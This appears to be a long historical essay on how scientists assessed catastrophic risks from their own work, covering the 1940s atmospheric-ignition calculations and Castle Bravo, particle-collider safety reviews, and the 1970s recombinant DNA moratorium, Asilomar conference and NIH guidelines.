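Atomic nuclei carry a positive charge, so they repel one another and never touch in ordinary air. In extremely hot air, some move fast enough to collide and react. The reaction that worried the physicists most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus. It releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), about four million times as much energy as a carbon atom releases when it burns. The two new nuclei fly into the surrounding air and heat it. If they heat it enough, the reaction spreads to more nitrogen.

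Hot air also loses energy. At these temperatures electrons come loose from their nuclei and give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them. The X-rays carry energy away through the surrounding air, so the hot air can keep burning only if fusion heats it faster than radiation cools it.

In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, whose physics Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. The three men called the ratio between the rates the safety factor:

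safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the safety factor is above 1, the fire goes out. For each nitrogen nucleus, they took the rate of gain to be:

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The cross section, σ, is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, and v is the speed at which they approach each other. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds at a given temperature. The factor of one half appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

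Nobody had measured σ for two nitrogen nuclei, so the three men exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They set σ at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which is about the size of the nuclei. In effect, they counted every collision as a reaction, even the slow ones in which the nuclei would have bounced apart. Experimenters firing neutrons at nitrogen had found cross sections of only about an eighth of a barn, even at the peaks. The three men also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV and that all of it stayed in the air nearby.

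On these assumptions, a nucleus in air at a temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, would gain about 1.3 MeV every millionth of a second, but radiation would carry away more. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, however, and was only about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which the three men found "disquieting".

The amount of energy needed to heat enough air to that temperature reassured them. The burning region would have to be wide enough for the fragments to give up their energy inside it, which meant a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. Such a ball contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At 10 MeV each nucleus would carry 15 MeV on average, so the nuclei alone would need 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases roughly 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every atom in it fissions, so heating the nuclei would take 1.2 million kilograms. After adding the energy that the electrons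 would absorb, the three men arrived at about 1.5 million. Even this assumed that all of a bomb's energy went into heating the ball of air, when they thought that at most 1 per cent would. The bomb used in the American Trinity test of July 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

A hydrogen bomb looked more dangerous because it would turn less of its energy into radiation. But in a burning region that large, escaping X-rays would collide with hot electrons and take still more energy from them. By the report's estimate, this would stop the burning within a few hundred metres.

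The three men were less confident in the report's last paragraphs. They admitted a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way than they had considered. They warned that even a fire that went out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through its shock and radioactivity. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and no satisfactory experiments supported it.

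Some of that work followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and seawater with twenty times as much deuterium as it has.

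### What the physicists knew before the first test

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished LA-602 thirteen months after Trinity, so the physicists deciding whether to go ahead with the test had to rely on earlier calculations, which are harder to reconstruct.

Bethe made the first check at Berkeley and found it "just incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. Serber remembered the danger as "a question only for a few hours". Konopinski later did a fuller calculation at Los Alamos. According to the laboratory's technical history, which the philosopher David Hawkins wrote soon after the war, the physicists assumed the largest cross sections that theory allowed and a temperature of 3 MeV, about a hundred times what they expected when deuterium began to burn. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains by a factor of 60.

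Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody could rule out ignition without measurements of nitrogen fusion, but the missing data probably mattered less than this suggests. The physicists had already assumed the worst cross section theory allowed, so if the theory was right, a measurement could only have made the danger look smaller.

People who had not seen the calculations worried for longer. Oppenheimer took Teller's question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday in Michigan. In his 1956 memoir, Compton described a meeting at his lakeside house, where they concluded that they needed more experiments. Serber remembered only a telephone call, and thought Oppenheimer had made a "big mistake" in mentioning the question at all. He wrote that the worry got into a document that went to Washington, where every so often someone noticed it and asked about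 it again.

*The Berkeley summer study*, a history of the 1942 meeting, describes the fear of igniting the atmosphere as "not entirely extinguished until the Trinity test". Enrico Fermi joked about it at the test, taking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. The flash was brighter and longer than James Conant had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

Bethe and Serber gave these accounts decades later, when they knew how it had turned out. A letter Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 is a little less comforting. Teller assured him that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a motive for making it look safe by comparison, but he was also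 one of the few people who had worked on the problem.

In March 1946, Bethe (1946) explained to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why a bomb would not ignite the air or water. A bomb contains so much inert material that the air or water around it reaches only about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of a star. Even at 20 million degrees, radiation would remove heat at least 10²⁶ times faster than the most likely reactions could produce it. Bethe expected future bombs to be safe too, but he thought each improved design would need to be checked in detail before a test.

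That answer did not satisfy everyone. The same month, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics but said that, to an outsider, the case for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He seems to have worried most that the public would turn against science if people later learned that the physicists had relied on flimsy arguments.

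### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, he had decided that the project should stop if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. She quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Some later accounts, including Horgan's, give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

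It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a number. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of disaster, nor any results that could yield one. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large.

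When an article in the *Bulletin* revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts doubt on the interview, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. Kent infers that Compton did give the figure, since he would surely have corrected such a damaging mistake. Compton had three years to do so before he died in 1962. He may well have said something of the kind, but there is no good evidence that he had set a limit before the test.

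If he did, his view was the opposite of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", because he would have let Germany win rather than accept a risk above a certain level. The limit was not especially cautious. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. That is fewer than the war killed on an average day, but the figure leaves out everyone who would never have been born.

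### Speer's story about Hitler

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, described a similar worry in Germany. In his memoir *Inside the Third Reich*, which Nautilus quotes, he wrote that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was certain to stop and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star, and sometimes joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

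Speer published this about 25 years after the war. He had served twenty years in prison for war crimes and had a reputation to repair. He also knew little physics. His question seems to have been about fission that would never stop, whereas Teller's was about fusion in the air. The conversations may well have taken place, but they don't show that Hitler gave up the bomb because he feared it would burn the planet. The German scientists' doubts about building one in wartime are enough to explain why he gave it up.

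### Castle Bravo and the trouble with reassuring calculations

Nobody is known to have delayed the bomb because of the ignition problem. Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on while others did the calculations in secret. Nearly everyone who could check the results was working on the bomb and wanted it to succeed. Teller, who had raised the danger, was also the keenest to build a bigger bomb. People who want a project to succeed may stop looking for mistakes once they get the answer they hoped for. But these scientists would have died with everyone else if the bomb had ignited the atmosphere, so they had a stronger reason to get the calculations right than most people who assess the safety of their own work.

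Scientists at Los Alamos sometimes made mistakes even when they had good reason to be careful. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess was a yield of 6 megatons, and they thought the maximum was 8. The bomb produced 15 megatons, the largest yield of any American nuclear test.

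The error lay in the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Natural lithium is a mixture of lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. Lithium-6 was scarce, so it made up only 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes. The designers expected the lithium-7 to contribute very little, but fast neutrons from the explosion broke it up too, making more tritium and therefore more fusion. Physicists had been interested in how both kinds of lithium produce tritium since the 1940s, according to *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024). The designers seem to have underestimated the effect of a known kind of reaction.

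Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and exposed nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation. One of the fishermen died. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider safety, the explosion also trapped scientists in their bunkers and affected ships outside the calculated danger zone.

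Bravo is weaker evidence against the ignition calculation than it first appears. The bomb's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so leaving out a reaction made their answer too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating an upper limit and had deliberately exaggerated the reactions they knew about. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of two and a half, would have exceeded their safety factor of 1.6 at 10 MeV, a temperature no bomb could produce in enough air, but would have made no difference to Bethe's factor of 10²⁶. The physicists' early mistakes about fusion had also tended to exaggerate the danger. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but later found this very hard to do.

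Still, Bravo is a reason to distrust the word "impossible". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use it to illustrate a general problem with safety calculations. The designers' basic theory was sound, but their model of the explosion left something out. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

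P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster would then be one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

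Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible makes the first term, the risk if his argument was sound, zero. It doesn't change the second, the risk that his argument was flawed and a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Someone who put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of ignition given such a flaw at three in a thousand, would arrive at three in a million. Nothing suggests that Compton reasoned this way, but the most sensible reading of his number is as a judgement about how often good physicists are wrong.

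Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster. There was a plausible way for a bomb to do it, because a bomb might be hot enough to make nuclei fuse.

### Particle colliders and public safety reviews

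Fifty years later, physicists did much the same in public. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new particle collider in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists published reviews of the danger, relying partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

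Outsiders could read these reviews and find mistakes in them. One group had said that an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group removed such reassurances and said that its theoretical arguments were convincing on their own. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation on the basis of the revised paper. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument from the Earth's survival. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, however rare survival may be. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

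The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, was better structured. Critics feared that the collider might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Such black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they could last and lose their charge, and grew fast enough to threaten the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues admired this structure but wanted further analysis before the collider ran.

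Some of the collider's defenders were less careful in public. One, quoted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), compared the danger to the tiny chance, under quantum mechanics, that a pen will fall through a table, though no critic had made that kind of argument.

Publication made errors easier to find, but the experts whose judgement counted were still mostly physicists who wanted the experiments to go ahead. Kent proposed agreeing on an acceptable risk well in advance and involving experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggested that one team estimate the risk, another argue that it is real, and the two repeatedly criticise each other's work. Teller and Bethe had done something similar at Berkeley in 1942, though by Serber's account their argument ended within hours.

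## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference, 1971–1982

Unlike the physicists who had feared that a bomb would burn the atmosphere, the biologists who became afraid of their own experiments in the 1970s could not calculate the danger. Nobody knew how long an altered bacterium would survive outside a laboratory or what it would do there, and the obvious way to find out was to make one.

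In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to study how genes work in animal cells by carrying foreign genes into them with a monkey virus called SV40. According to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast about the controversy, his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to reverse the experiment by putting the virus's DNA into bacteria, which would copy it every time they divided.

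The usual method relies on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosomes. An enzyme cuts open the plasmids and cuts up DNA from another organism. When a biologist mixes the pieces, some of the loops close with foreign DNA inside. The biologist puts these loops into bacteria, and each daughter cell inherits a copy. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* points out that the foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, while the bacterium has thousands of its own.

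Mertz's bacterium, *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), lives in the human gut, and SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. If bacteria carrying SV40 DNA settled in people's intestines and passed from one person to another, they might spread cancer. Mertz described the plan in June 1971 on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, near New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was so alarmed that he telephoned Berg. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack as later calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Fredrickson took part in these events himself as director, from 1975 to 1981, of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

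Berg was outraged at first. Then he consulted friends and colleagues, many of whom were uneasy too. There was no hard evidence of danger, but he later said, "I couldn't convince myself that it was totally without any risk." He was willing to take the risk himself but doubted that he had the right to take it for the people around him. That autumn he put off inserting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. A co-worker left the following spring, and the group never went back to the original plan.

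Some reassuring evidence already existed. SV40 had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, so millions of people had received the virus itself. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no sign that the vaccine had changed cancer rates, but wanted a fuller search. A Yale scientist suggested that controlling cancer might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, objected that the people who died might have no connection with the research.

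### A technique that anyone could use

Berg's decision to stop gave little protection once other people could do the same experiment. His group's method had needed six enzymes, which probably no other laboratory had. In 1972 Mertz discovered that a single enzyme, EcoRI, left cut DNA with "sticky" ends that would join to any other DNA cut the same way, which reduced the number of enzymes needed to two. In her words, a "bright high school student" might now manage it as a science project.

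Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the enzyme EcoRI to join two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. They put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*, which copied it. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual meeting in New Hampshire, and someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." That afternoon two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the scientists still there voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to look into the problem. They also decided to publish the letter.

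The academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile, other scientists were asking Cohen for his plasmid, the only one then known to work for such experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them were planning the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier. "I was really shocked," he recalled. Their requests are good evidence that the moratorium that followed stopped work people were already preparing to do.

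### The Berg letter of July 1974

Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. He recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. None of the seven was a plasmid expert. When Cohen found out, he worried that they would restrict his field and spare their own, and he threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign theirs. Boyer and two other Stanford scientists also signed, bringing the number of signatories to eleven.

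Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. This included plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature.
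- Type 2: joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself, such as the DNA of another virus.

Scientists were to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee did not ask anyone to stop joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, but said researchers should weigh such plans carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. It asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The committee conceded that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

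The word "moratorium" does not appear in the letter. The zoologist Matthew Cobb, interviewed for the Science History Institute's podcast, traces its use in this case to the debates over atomic weapons. Biologists had been thinking about those weapons at least since Pollack's telephone call.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists also came, having agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT and one of the organisers, warned the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. He also ruled out discussing the technique's use in genetic engineering or weapons.

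The scientists at Asilomar argued a good deal. The working group on plasmids proposed a detailed classification of experiments, with precautions for each class. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which members of the working group had handled organisms that could cause one. The members sheepishly admitted they had too little experience.

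The virologists were more relaxed, and all but one of their working group thought that most experiments could go ahead under the existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. The dissenter, Andrew Lewis of NIH, wanted the work to wait for carriers that were safe at least in theory. A day later the whole group signed a revised report that endorsed using weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories.

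Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, had probably influenced them. He had spent part of the second afternoon promoting what he called biological containment, which meant working with bacteria and carriers that would die outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. Some of the scientists stayed up late that night and had a design for a safer carrier on paper by morning.

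On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if someone fell ill. He discussed negligence and strict liability, and suggested that even the secretary of labor might have authority over their experiments. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and Berg put it to a vote just before lunch the next day. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing the wording. Anderson explained years later that he voted in favour because he had not had time to think everything through and so could not be completely negative.

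Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the main principle, which was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They expected to start strict and relax the rules as they learned more. They described four levels of containment and a class of experiments that nobody should do yet:

| Level | Main precautions | Example |
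|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | DNA from most cold-blooded animals, in the safest available bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure that keeps air flowing into the room; weakened bacteria and carriers | DNA from mammals, birds and many animal viruses |
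| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria and carriers | Giving the more dangerous human pathogens resistance to further antibiotics |
| Deferred | None considered adequate | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes; more than 10 litres of bacteria making a harmful product |

The organisers admitted that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The levels were only informed guesses, but they let most of the research resume.

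### Why scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Grace (2015) says the same in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but she relies on Berg, who had every reason to remember it that way. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a quiet violation could have gone unnoticed. Not long before the moratorium, however, Lewis had persuaded NIH to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who agreed in writing to take precautions, and a number of them broke that agreement. No comparable story about the moratorium seems to have come out, even though the field was full of competitors with a motive to tell one.

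The field's small size helped. Berg and his co-signers knew most of the people who could do the experiments, and Cohen controlled the plasmid that many of them wanted. The moratorium was also limited. It lasted seven months, with a meeting already planned to reconsider it, and covered only two types of experiment. Grace notes that the committee kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. Even so, some scientists gave up work in progress. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop type 1 experiments he had already begun and urged colleagues to go further than Berg had asked.

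A few public agencies paid for most of the research, though their funding mattered more for the later rules than for the moratorium. In France, the state research agency imposed similar limits when it reviewed grants in the summer of 1974. In the United States, NIH didn't enforce the moratorium, but any scientist who ignored it would soon have been applying to NIH for another grant.

The threats of lawsuits and outside regulation also came too late to explain much of the compliance with the moratorium. Dworkin gave his talk the night before the moratorium ended. Grace's sources widely credit him with frightening the scientists into agreeing on rules. Many of those at Asilomar hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from doing it.

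None of these scientists had to worry that an enemy would use the pause to get ahead. They competed for discoveries, but nobody would fall behind if everyone stopped. That made the moratorium far easier to accept than Szilard's secrecy plan of 1939, which the French had refused to join.

### The NIH guidelines and the dispute in Cambridge

NIH's new advisory committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. On 23 June 1976, NIH (1976) announced full guidelines, binding from that day on its own laboratories and on everyone it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was much like a hospital's microbiology laboratory, to P4, in which scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Three levels of biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 allowed ordinary *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories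 had been growing since the 1920s. EK2 and EK3 required strains that were much less likely to survive outside the laboratory, for example because they needed nutrients that are scarce in nature. The guidelines specified both kinds of containment for each kind of experiment and banned some experiments.

Many people outside the field thought this wasn't enough. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research in the city. It appointed a review board that included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nurse, an engineer and a social worker. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

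The board's decision is better evidence for the guidelines than the vote at Asilomar, because the board's members had no experiments of their own waiting. It also suggests that scientists had less to fear from the public than many of them thought.

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risk (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Berg told Grace that he thought people lost interest in a ban once the research promised to make money. National law never required private companies to follow the NIH guidelines, but by most accounts they did. They had good reason to, since they could be sued and could afford the equipment.

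### Testing whether the bacteria were dangerous

Showing that an altered *E. coli* K-12 was dangerous would have meant showing that it could survive in people, spread its new genes and cause disease. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, studied the first two steps. They gave K-12 to volunteers by mouth, then looked for it in the volunteers' stools and checked whether it had passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. They told the Asilomar meeting that the risk of such transfers was low, and published their results a few months later.

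In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider the third step. They agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. A gut bacterium needs several abilities at once to cause disease, such as clinging to the intestinal wall, and K-12 had lost too many of them during its decades in the laboratory. The same year, Curtiss's work on a weakened strain to meet the NIH rules convinced him that ordinary K-12 was much safer than he had feared.

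The best-known experiment was closer to what had frightened Pollack. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led a team that put the complete DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into K-12. They chose polyoma because it infects mice very easily and leaves antibodies in their blood, so they could detect even a slight infection. The team fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid caused no infections. Injections of some other recombinant forms, with two copies of the viral DNA end to end, did cause infections, though far less readily than the virus itself.

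NIH officials found this reassuring. Critics replied that *E. coli* doesn't normally carry polyoma at all, so the team had shown that recombinant DNA could open a new route of infection, even if a poor one. The critics had a point about polyoma, but the result was still strong evidence against the risk of a cancer epidemic. Bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA were much less infectious than the virus itself, which some laboratories already kept.

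Recombinant DNA research itself also provided reassurance that a ban was unnecessary. It showed that many animal genes contain stretches that a cell must cut out of the gene's working copy before it can make a protein. Bacteria generally can't do this, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make anything harmful in them. Nobody at Asilomar could have known this, and a permanent ban would have prevented some of the experiments that revealed it.

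### Relaxing the rules, 1978–1982

NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially in December 1978, lowering the containment levels for most experiments and exempting the least worrying ones. It also enlarged the advisory committee from a small group of mostly scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. NIH did not issue a full plan for assessing the risks until September 1979, so the 1978 changes seem to have depended more on expert judgement and years without an accident than on a planned series of tests.

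More changes to the guidelines followed every few months. In January 1980 NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research entirely. By then Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar meeting, and Allan Campbell of Stanford wanted to make the guidelines voluntary and drop the penalties for breaking them. The advisory committee rejected this in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

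That June the committee also decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons. Its members reasoned that a 1972 international convention already covered such work. They did not know that the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention and sent five scientists to Asilomar, was secretly using gene splicing to make such weapons.

### Did Asilomar succeed?

Asilomar is often cited as proof that scientists can govern themselves. Grace tested this claim, mainly to see what it might mean for efforts to prepare for AI. She read the histories and interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church, who was not at the meeting but entered the field around that time. She concluded that the scientists achieved most of their short-term goals but probably prevented no disaster, because there was almost no danger.

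It is harder to say whether the precautions would have prevented a disaster. Grace imagines a laboratory that lets an organism escape about once a month until better precautions halve the chance. If the organism causes a stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm. If one escape would devastate civilisation, they delay the devastation by about a month. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their makers had believed. Grace doubts that the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field if the evidence had looked worse but remained uncertain. They wanted to get back to work, and some objected on principle to any limit on science. Pollack told an interviewer that he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own research had been at stake.

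Watson soon decided that the alarm had been a mistake, and Anderson called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" who knew almost nothing about infectious disease. Anderson's criticism is more serious, because he and Smith had brought relevant evidence to the meeting and few people there could judge it. The plasmid group had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but by Fredrickson's account the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on that point.

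In the scientists' defence, few of them had claimed that a disaster was likely. A small chance of an epidemic can justify a short delay, and Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the decision by the harmless decades that followed. Given what people knew in 1974, a seven-month pause on two types of experiment was a modest precaution. The strict guidelines are harder to defend after the Falmouth meeting, yet NIH took another year and a half to relax them. The guidelines did have one lasting benefit, which Berg and Church both mention. Many molecular biologists had come from other fields and handled microbes carelessly, and the new rules taught them to stop pipetting cultures by mouth.

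The agreement at Asilomar may also have been less solid than the vote suggests. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare", and Cohen said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, and they edited the statement again after participants approved it. Yet Watson, Lederberg and Cohen all objected openly, so at least famous scientists could dissent.

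A different complaint is that the organisers got agreement by leaving out the hardest questions. Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist, led the first team to isolate a single gene, in 1969, and then told a press conference he feared what governments might do with such work. He turned down a late invitation to Asilomar because he didn't want to be the only person there in favour of stopping altogether. He and other members of the activist group Science for the People sent an open letter instead. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, and compared the meeting to "asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes".

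Blue and Hogan make a modern version of this argument in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They draw on the scholar Ben Hurlbut, who objects that the Asilomar model lets the people who stand to profit from a technology decide which of its dangers count. The public then learns about the problem from the experts and is expected to accept their solution. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, complained that the organisers considered only the experiments that scientists wanted to do and ignored commercial and military uses.

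Berg and Baltimore replied that the meeting worked because its agenda was narrow. Biologists could agree on air filters and weakened bacteria because these were technical questions. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and he was surely right that a vote in California would not have stopped the Soviet programme. One of the working groups did warn about military uses and recommend a treaty against them. But their defence also limits what Asilomar can show. The meeting succeeded in preventing laboratory accidents, a problem that the participants had the knowledge and authority to deal with.

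Some of the organisers came to accept part of the criticism. In 2000 they returned to Asilomar with historians, ethicists, lawyers and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, the participants concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become too polarised for a consensus and too many scientists had a financial interest in the outcome.

### The 2025 anniversary and the 2026 draft

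About 300 people, including many young researchers, met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that a "very tiny number" of people did this kind of work in 1975, so it could be kept under some control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide how to use them. Participants also discussed newer dangers, including mirror life. John Marken of the California Institute of Technology said that some engineers now want microbes to live outdoors, for example in concrete to repair cracks. Biological containment doesn't help in such cases because the microbes must survive to be useful.

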